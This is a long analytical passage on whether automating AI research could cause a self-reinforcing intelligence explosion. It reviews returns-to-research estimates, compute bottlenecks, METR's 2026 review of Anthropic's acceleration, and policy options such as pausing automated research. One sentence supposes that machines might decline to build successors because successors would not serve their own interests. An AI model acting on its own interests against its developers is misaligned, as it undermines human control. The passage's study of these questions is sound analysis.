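Estimates for chips and the whole economy are not very good guides to AI software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at how quickly research had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. They also thought there might be ways around two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system and the cost of experiments.

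Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research and measured labour by the number of different authors publishing in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values below 1, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with growth that slows down.

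Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress would accelerate if the central estimates were right. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that every doubling of software quality makes growth 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. To get a date, they assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly the efficiency of training improves through software alone. Nine doublings then take about 17 months:

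4.5 × (1 - 0.76^9) / (1 - 0.76) ≈ 17

At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The date depends on λ as well as r. An average λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas in Jones's model λ is at most 1. The number of authors may be a poor measure of effort, and the figure for λ may include the effect of something else that was growing, such as computing power. If r stays at about 1.4, the same method gives 23 months instead of 17 when λ is 1, and 44 months when λ is 0.5.

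Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, gives some reason to expect a low λ. He is a futurist who thinks AI will advance very fast but doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. He thinks experiments with many AI agents working in parallel suggest that extra agents solve problems faster but do little to help solve harder ones, and that this benefit shrinks very quickly. He grants that the data are limited. If he is right, an estimate of 20 million artificial researchers doesn't help much in predicting how much they would discover.

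The estimates may also measure the wrong kind of progress. They use training efficiency, the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability, but the size of the artificial workforce depends more directly on the computing power needed to run a trained system. Better training efficiency mainly makes artificial researchers more capable rather than more numerous, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could be too generous. It could also be too cautious, because one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

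Thorstad has doubts about the link between computing power and intelligence, and cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five fields, performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Even so, a thousandfold gain in efficiency might make a machine much less than a thousand times as capable.

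In *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which Smith summarises, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. That conclusion alone doesn't contradict Ho and Whitfill, whose β is also well above zero, because an explosion depends on whether β is larger than λ. The rise in spending doesn't directly measure the returns to labour either, since spending on AI includes the cost of chips.

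Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as current data suggest just to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, so this conclusion is not entirely independent of the 2025 estimate.

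### Experiments need computing power

All these calculations account for growth in labour but ignore the other inputs to research. AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training a model on expensive chips. Better software can multiply the number of artificial researchers within weeks, but it can't build chip factories. If research needs labour and computing power in fairly fixed proportions, millions of new researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

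Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally at the start and only labour grows. The effective amount of research then rises as follows:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
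| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,500 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, the two are complements, and research reaches a ceiling however much labour there is. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and labour can take the place of computing power. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but in this example r would be halved, so a value of 1.4 would fall to 0.7.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and computing power changed as relative prices changed. If computing becomes cheaper compared with wages and a company buys much more of it per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

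Their two specifications gave opposite results. The first counts computing power itself and gives an elasticity of around 2.6, so labour could easily replace computing power. The second counts the number of experiments at the scale of the most advanced models. As those models grew, each such experiment needed far more computing power, so its price rose even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gives an elasticity close to zero, which would mean a severe bottleneck.

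The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, they can run more and more experiments on the same chips as their methods improve. If they need experiments that grow in proportion to the largest models, more efficient software doesn't by itself let them run more. It reduces the compute needed for a given experiment, but it also lets them train a more advanced model on the same chips, which then requires larger experiments.

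There is evidence for both views. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when it uses little, so a small experiment could have underestimated it. But researchers already predict the performance of large models by extrapolating from very small ones. Whitfill and Wu also point out that more labour can make up for fewer experiments, because researchers can design each one more carefully and choose the most promising. Data from four companies aren't enough to tell which view is closer to the truth, particularly for a workforce thousands of times larger than any they have employed.

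The same problem affects the estimates of r themselves. Labour and computing power grew together during the period Ho and Whitfill studied, so their method may credit researchers with progress that depended on more chips. If the two inputs grew equally fast and each deserves half the credit, an estimated r of 1.4 would again correspond to 0.7 for labour alone. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this biases r upwards. They also list omissions that might bias it downwards. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

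### Tasks, data and waiting

Some parts of research may also be hard to automate. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, in which nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth can't be sped up at all. The whole process can then become at most ten times as fast. If 99 percent can be sped up without limit, the maximum is a hundred times as fast, and with 99.9 percent it is a thousand. A bottleneck that shrinks quickly enough may therefore never stop the acceleration.

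Davidson and three colleagues study this possibility in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). Their model covers software and hardware research, and lets progress in one help the other. According to Chan and colleagues, it shows that sufficiently fast automation in both fields could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

Software and hardware research can together sustain accelerating growth even if neither could alone. Suppose, to simplify, that research is fully automated and r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for hardware, each too low on its own. Doubling the workforce of artificial researchers then supports 0.7 doublings of software quality and 0.5 of hardware quality. Because the size of the workforce depends on software quality multiplied by hardware quality, these add up to 1.2 doublings of the workforce, enough for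 growth to speed up. The hardware improvements would still have to wait for new chip factories.

The model gives conditions for an explosion, but there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation or for how long. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can take over any work people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to write down. If that work stays at 1 percent of the total, it caps the speed-up at a hundredfold, which would still allow a very dramatic acceleration.

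Training data are another possible limit. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the internet will not have enough text to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results quickly. Results in much of AI research can also be checked quickly. Progress in biology might lag because feedback there comes from slow and expensive experiments.

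Finally, some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. A major training run can last three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. A single new model could bring several doublings at once. But unless the researchers could keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch, they would have to do much of their work with models several doublings out of date. Chan and colleagues think doing this might be possible but don't know how far it could go.

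### Beyond the range of the data

Every estimate of r for AI comes from research that people did or at least directed. Economists have mostly tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, with a workforce that grew slowly by comparison. Nobody knows whether λ would stay the same if a company quickly went from thousands of researchers to millions. Some problems have to be solved in order, so a million researchers can't start on the second until someone has finished the first.

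Recent speed-ups are only a limited test of the equation. *Iron Makes Iron* cites a METR study which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but people were still involved and the company's computing power was also growing.

Even perfect measurements of r today would not show how long it will stay above 1. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach physical and computational limits. If their equation continued to hold past the 17-month mark, software would become infinitely good after about 19 months, which they agree is impossible. Data from a limited period of growth can't establish a singularity, because under Ord's conditions a singularity depends on the whole future course of the growth.

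A tenfold acceleration requires much less. On the central estimates, r has to stay high for only about 8.5 doublings, a roughly 360-fold improvement in software. Under Moore's law, r stayed high for far longer, so Thorstad's general point about diminishing returns is not enough to rule out a tenfold acceleration. His demand for strong evidence is still reasonable, because the estimates are barely above the threshold and the correction for computing power could push them below it. Better estimates would require figures that AI companies mostly keep private, including how they divide their research budgets between human researchers, experiments and the computers that run artificial researchers.

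## Measurements of AI doing AI research

Outsiders saw some of these private figures in 2026. AI companies published more about how they use AI in their own research, and Anthropic gave METR access to much of its internal data for eleven weeks.

These measurements can show that AI does much of the work, or that models are improving quickly, without showing that growth is self-reinforcing. A company could have AI do nine-tenths of its programming and still progress at its old pace if another, slower part of research set that pace. In self-reinforcing growth, AI would speed up progress, and the better AI that resulted would speed it up further.

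Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some test, and AI assistants then double the pace to 20. If the next models help researchers no more than the current ones do, the pace stays at 20. With self-reinforcing growth, the better models would raise it to 30, then to 50, and so on. Someone measuring this could get the pace wrong, credit AI with a change that had another cause, or mistake a single jump in pace for a continuing rise.

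### Trials, surveys and counts of code

METR ran the best-controlled test, though on ordinary programming rather than AI research. In early 2025, it let experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks and forbade it on the rest. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), according to a February update (METR 2026). In a later trial, developers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the tools of late 2025 probably sped developers up, perhaps by much more than these estimates, because the people and tasks missing from the experiment may be those that AI helps most.

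People report larger gains in surveys. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR expected the figure for speed to be higher, since doing a task faster doesn't always add much value. Respondents said the tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The reported and forecast gains keep rising, though by a smaller factor each year. But the 30 percent gain reported for March 2025 falls in the same period in which METR's trial, with different people, found a loss.

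Anthropic used a survey of its own staff in a February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. In May, METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was small, its wording was poor, and people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

AI companies seemed to be releasing models faster that spring. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its more powerful Mythos model two months later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have produced it with an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in computing power.

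Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much a model speeds up the development of the next one, because they only measure what the model can do. For example, on a test of reproducing published research from the original code and data, AI systems went from about 20 percent success in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing research is a step towards doing it, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone's research went faster.

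Anthropic instead reported internal figures showing that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this increase meant for research. Under every standard economic model that Kwa (2026) considered, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

If every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, eight times as much code means eight times as many projects. If code can partly replace other work, the gain is smaller. For example, if the elasticity of substitution is 1 and coding and other work are equally important, eight times as much code yields about 2.8 times as much research.

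This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, but AI may simply write longer programs. One reader replied to Kwa that easier coding lets people test more ideas without helping them come up with better ones. A team might then write eight programs to find the one idea it would previously have chosen by thinking harder. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Even if researchers did twice as much work, the company's models would not improve twice as fast if a shortage of computing power delayed experiments.

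### How much of the research does AI lead?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

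The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so little should depend on whether the estimate is above or below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

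In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate Claude's share. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

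Claude's share of the work does not measure how much faster research goes, however. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The share could therefore rise steeply with little effect on speed. AI can also speed up work that people lead, which doesn't count towards Claude's share, so research could double in speed while the share was still small.

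OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human employee. Staff were also running more experiments and giving the agents more complex tasks. But OpenAI had more computing power than before, and people still had to steer the work. The number of days an agent runs also doesn't measure what it achieves.

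In September, Naam argued from OpenAI's data that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process, and that the overall rate of AI progress showed no sign of rising. The blog noahpinion published his argument and later summarised it. He also expected any acceleration to take exponentially more money and computing power, because AI research has diminishing returns.

Even if AI could handle only short pieces of research, it could still speed up research a lot, because an assistant that does many short tasks can save a researcher much of the day. The claim that progress had not sped up was a stronger objection, but Naam could see only the models that companies had released.

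### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also covers unreleased models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They examined the unreleased models' benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, the number of staff and the use of AI across the company. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

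METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

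Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that one could still argue from the released models alone that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but he thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included.

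The factor also depends on how one analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicate, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide.

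To show a feedback loop, METR also had to find out why progress had sped up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. That computing power has kept growing at the pace it had before October 2025, which can't easily explain why progress sped up.

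The 80 percent figure is a judgement, not a measurement. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about twelve times as productive, double the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. A twelvefold gain on some tasks is consistent with a twofold gain overall. If AI makes half of all research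 work twelve times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. This is only modest evidence against the view that millions of artificial researchers would spend their time waiting for chips, because a company that avoids a bottleneck at twice its old pace can still hit one at twenty times that pace. METR also says that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in its current view.

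### Private data and a company's own index

Few people can check these measurements. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. In several cases, it could not clearly describe what was missing. The public version therefore relies heavily on AECI, although METR gave other evidence more weight.

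Smith, in noahpinion, objects that AECI is Anthropic's own index, not the better-known public one, and that readers have to guess how much of the rest to believe. A company that chooses the benchmarks in its index could, even unintentionally, choose those on which it is improving fastest. METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. AI companies train their models on such tasks because a computer can grade the answers, so the models may improve faster at them than at vaguer work, such as choosing a good research question. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

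Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded on the day METR published its report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worry METR. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

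This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret, but it doesn't help outsiders judge the result. They have to rely on METR, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company that is getting faster. But METR thought that Anthropic's public report in August had erred toward understatement, so exaggeration is not the obvious explanation.

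An index turns benchmark scores into points, and a claim that progress has doubled also depends on a point meaning the same at the top of the scale as lower down. Even complete openness would not remove this difficulty, which Ord and Walsh raised about measuring intelligence. METR's result is best understood as a claim about the speed of progress on this index, supported by private evidence that the speed-up is real.

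### Has the pace stopped rising?

METR's estimate compares the average pace of two periods. Even if it is exactly right, the rise from 1 to 1.9 could be the start of self-reinforcing acceleration or a one-time gain from good coding assistants, after which progress continues steadily at the higher pace. Hanson's account of economic history contains jumps of that kind, each followed by a long period of exponential growth.

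Some of METR's evidence suggests that AI's contribution grew during the year, and METR sees a significant risk that more capable models will speed up progress further. But it takes more data to tell whether the pace is rising or steady than to compare two averages. Li and colleagues calculate how much more in the simplest case they could construct.

In the model, improvements arrive one at a time, after random waits, and each multiplies the quality of AI software by the same factor. An observer records every wait and then chooses between steady exponential growth, in which improvements keep arriving at the same average rate, and accelerating growth, in which each improvement raises that rate by a fixed percentage. Because the waits are random, a few short ones in a row could occur by chance even if growth is steady.

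If the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of error either way, the number of improvements needed is approximately

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. For small values, ℓ is close to the percentage increase, so 1 percent corresponds to about 0.01. The observer then needs about 69 improvements. If each improvement raises the rate by only half as much, the observer needs about 1.6 times as many, and not twice as many, because the two hypotheses drift further apart with every improvement.

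The corresponding number of months depends on the size of the improvements. The table uses Chan and colleagues' central estimates, including an initial pace equivalent to software quality doubling every 4.5 months.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected months of watching | Expected months left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 130 | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | about 30 | 11 | 6 |
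| 100% | about 9 | 17 | 2 |

An observer can recognise the acceleration early if progress consists of many small steps, because the luck averages out, but if it consists of a few large ones, such as major new models, the observer becomes sure only when nearly all the time before the singularity has passed. The singularity in the last column is the point at which the equation breaks down, so it is not a forecast for real machines, but progress would become much faster in the months before it.

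Real observers are in a worse position, because the calculation assumes that they see every improvement as it happens and know both the original pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues estimate, without proof, that observers who don't know the original pace need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If observers know only that the acceleration is above zero, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to notice. The model also assumes that acceleration began at the start of the record, whereas METR had to look for a change partway through.

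The model leaves out METR's ability to ask researchers what they use AI for and see whether newer AI systems help them more than older ones did. This evidence about the cause might reveal a feedback loop before the curve does.

A late warning could leave too little time to respond. Assume that each improvement doubles software quality and that a response takes twelve months to prepare. For a 95 percent chance of being ready before the singularity, preparation has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. At the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues assumed, the chance would already be below 95 percent.

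But the wait could also be very long. Li and colleagues turn one of the uncertain estimates of r, the returns to research, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09, into a probability distribution. It gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1, the threshold for acceleration. In half of those cases the singularity comes within 17.3 months, but in 15 percent of them it takes more than five years, and in 7 percent more than ten. Even though a singularity is certain in all of these cases in the model, the average wait is infinite, because r might be only just above 1. Li and colleagues chose this distribution for illustration, so the percentages show how widely uncertainty about r spreads the possible dates but are little help in predicting when a singularity would happen.

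Ord's conditions already imply that a singularity would not happen if each improvement took a fixed time to start helping research. Li and colleagues calculate that, in the long run, the logarithm of software quality would still be multiplied by r during each such delay. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the total number of doublings since the start would grow by about 39 percent every three months.

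### Forecasts and surveys

METR's report changed many forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put the chance of an acceleration like the one that occurred at about 4 percent. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for an AI system able to take over AI research from around 2030 to 2027. The group's forecasters, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, now all expect such a system in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Mowshowitz thinks a system that can take over AI research is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

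These forecasts don't independently support METR's estimate, since the forecasters name the report as their most important source. They also extrapolate from a trend about one year long. The forecasters could be right if the pace keeps rising, but a single jump in pace would have produced much the same data so far.

In late 2023, before any of these measurements, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. A little over half of those asked thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

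The question was about technology in general rather than machine intelligence, and its premise was that AI would do nearly all the research. Someone could agree with the argument and still doubt that AI will get that far, or expect the tenfold speed-up to level off soon afterwards. The answers do suggest that AI researchers were divided about the feedback loop, with no consensus that it would run away or that it was implausible.

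## Whether human choice could prevent it

Grace and her colleagues asked what would happen if AI did nearly all research and development. People could still decide not to let it, and none of the growth equations includes that decision. The equations describe what happens as long as companies keep their computers running and use each improved system to develop the next one. So even a sound argument for runaway growth shows only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Prinz reads Chalmers's conclusion this way, as "likely, but not quite inevitable".

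### What could get in the way

Chalmers sorts his defeaters using the principle that people who are able to do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. A series of ever more intelligent machines could therefore fail to appear because circumstances were bad or because nobody wanted it enough. He calls the first a situational defeater and the second a motivational defeater.

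Disasters and shortages are situational obstacles. Chalmers can't rule out a world war or a nanotechnology accident that ends technological progress before machines reach the human level, and machines might cause such a disaster themselves. He worries less about shortages. Most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of a resource, but he expects known energy sources to last for many generations of machines, and those machines would probably find more.

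Motivational defeaters are cases where people or machines are unwilling to bring about a singularity, or actively prevent it. People may lose enthusiasm as it gets closer, or governments may block the research by legal, financial or military means, though Chalmers doubts they could do so indefinitely. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because people designed them to be reluctant or because they realised successors would not be in their interests.

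Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but finds it far from obvious that there will be any. Others in the symposium disagreed about the main obstacle. Awret reports that McDermott and the writer Pamela McCorduck expected the process itself to fail, while the AI researcher Murray Shanahan took motivational defeaters more seriously.

To prevent superintelligence altogether, a defeater also has to last. A war that set technology back five hundred years might only postpone superintelligence.

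### Will people build whatever they can?

The most general argument that nothing will prevent a singularity applies to all technology. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. On this view, funding may affect which capabilities come first, but people will eventually obtain the neglected ones too, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made them very easy to develop.

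Suppose a government bans a training run that costs a billion dollars, and the cost of the same run halves every year. After ten years it costs about a million dollars, and after twenty, about a thousand. The government would have to watch a few companies at first and almost everyone later. It could slow the fall in cost by also restricting research that makes training cheaper, but then the ban would cover much more than the dangerous machine.

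The conjecture doesn't depend on self-reinforcing growth. Bostrom allows that history could have gone differently, with slow invention in place of the Industrial Revolution, and that would still be enough in the long run. For the same reason, the conjecture can't show that superintelligence will come soon.

Bostrom recognises that the conjecture might be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or people might never develop a technology within their reach even though other research continued. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be an example of the second case, so anyone who uses the conjecture to show that a ban must fail is assuming what they need to prove.

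He also points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it. They might build a machine that could design its own successors and leave it switched off. Anyone who argues that a singularity will happen has to explain why somebody would switch the machine on.

### Competition

People who doubt that human choice could prevent a singularity usually point to competition, which Vinge thought would defeat any law against advances in automation. Chalmers heard a similar argument when he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American government might block superhuman AI because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, because blocking it would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

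Whether that reasoning works depends on how dangerous the competitors think the machine is. Suppose two states can each build it or hold back. A state that builds it alone gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. If both build it, neither gains an advantage. If either state builds it, there is also some chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100 points.

If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the expected loss is 5 points, and each state does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. Both therefore build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected loss is 20 points. A state that builds alone then loses 10 points on average, so neither has a reason to build if it trusts the other not to. But a state that expects its rival to build does better by building too, because it loses 20 points instead of 30.

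In this example, enough fear removes the temptation to build alone. Vinge's claim that even terrified governments would press on therefore holds only if governments distrust one another or disagree about the danger. Distrust is a serious obstacle, but inspections can reduce it. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to check that countries and companies keep to any future agreement on the pace of AI.

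Competition can also give states a reason to stop one another from developing advanced AI. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might threaten or attack a country before it gained that advantage. This would be a dangerous way to prevent a singularity.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a technical solution, an "AI Nanny" with slightly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It would prevent anyone from starting a singularity, either forever or until people understood how to make one go well. Chalmers thinks the idea is worth taking seriously, but points out that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, somebody would probably have an ordinary system one level more intelligent. An enormous worldwide project might stay ahead,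 but a single breakaway group could ruin the plan.

### An argument from physics

The physicist Frank Tipler claims that human choice can't affect the outcome at all. Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, argues that the known laws of physics require a singularity. He gave an outline of the underlying proof in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (Horgan, 2024). Together with the version that Chalmers summarises, it runs roughly as follows:

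1. Black holes slowly evaporate. If one evaporated completely, it would violate unitarity, a law of quantum mechanics under which physical processes never destroy information.
2. In a universe that expanded forever, every black hole would evaporate completely. The universe must therefore collapse before that happens.
3. If event horizons (boundaries that signals can't cross) existed at the end of the collapse, the entropy of the universe would have to fall towards zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, so there can be no event horizons.
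4. Only intelligent life could steer the collapse in a way that eliminates them.
5. Carbon-based life could not survive so close to the end, so there must be artificial intelligence.

*The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography* (2001) also argues from the evaporation of black holes that the universe has a finite future.

Chalmers says he lacks the expertise to assess the physics, but expects most physicists to question whether evaporation violates unitarity and whether the universe must collapse. He also finds gaps at the end of the argument, since the survivors could be a natural form of life not based on carbon, and machines of human intelligence or less might be able to do the steering.

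In the interview with Horgan, Tipler says that the intelligence of these survivors must grow without limit. If he is right, human-level machines would not be enough. But the survivors' intelligence could grow slowly over the remaining life of the universe, and they could descend from a species on another planet. Humanity might therefore ban advanced AI forever without breaking any law of physics. Even if every step of Tipler's argument is sound, it doesn't show that intelligence will grow in a rapid, self-reinforcing way, or that people will start that process.

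### Slowing down and breaking the loop

The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen. He supposes that AI can start one once it reaches some threshold of ability. Halving the pace of progress would then only delay the explosion, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. To prevent it, people would have to stop AI progress completely. Smith thinks they could slow progress if they were frightened enough, but he doesn't think they could stop it.

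Smith is right that progress at a slower but steady pace would still reach the threshold, though it might not if the pace kept falling. If progress halved every year, all future progress would add up to only two years' worth at today's rate. But that would amount to a gradual halt, which Smith thinks is impossible, so this possibility doesn't support the moderate policy he criticises.

His claim that only a complete halt would work is harder to defend. An intelligence explosion requires AI systems to do most of the research that improves AI, so a government could prevent one by forbidding companies to hand that research over to machines, while still letting people improve AI. Chan and colleagues suggest less drastic measures of this kind, such as limits on how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period, and ways to pause particular automated research projects in data centres.

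Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because AI already writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, and there is no obvious point at which assistance becomes automation. Inspectors would need to see research that companies keep secret.

Keeping the feedback loop open would also not prevent superintelligence. Smith expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years at the present, steady rate of progress. People worried only about self-reinforcing progress could settle for keeping the loop open, but those worried about superintelligence at any speed would have to stop much more.

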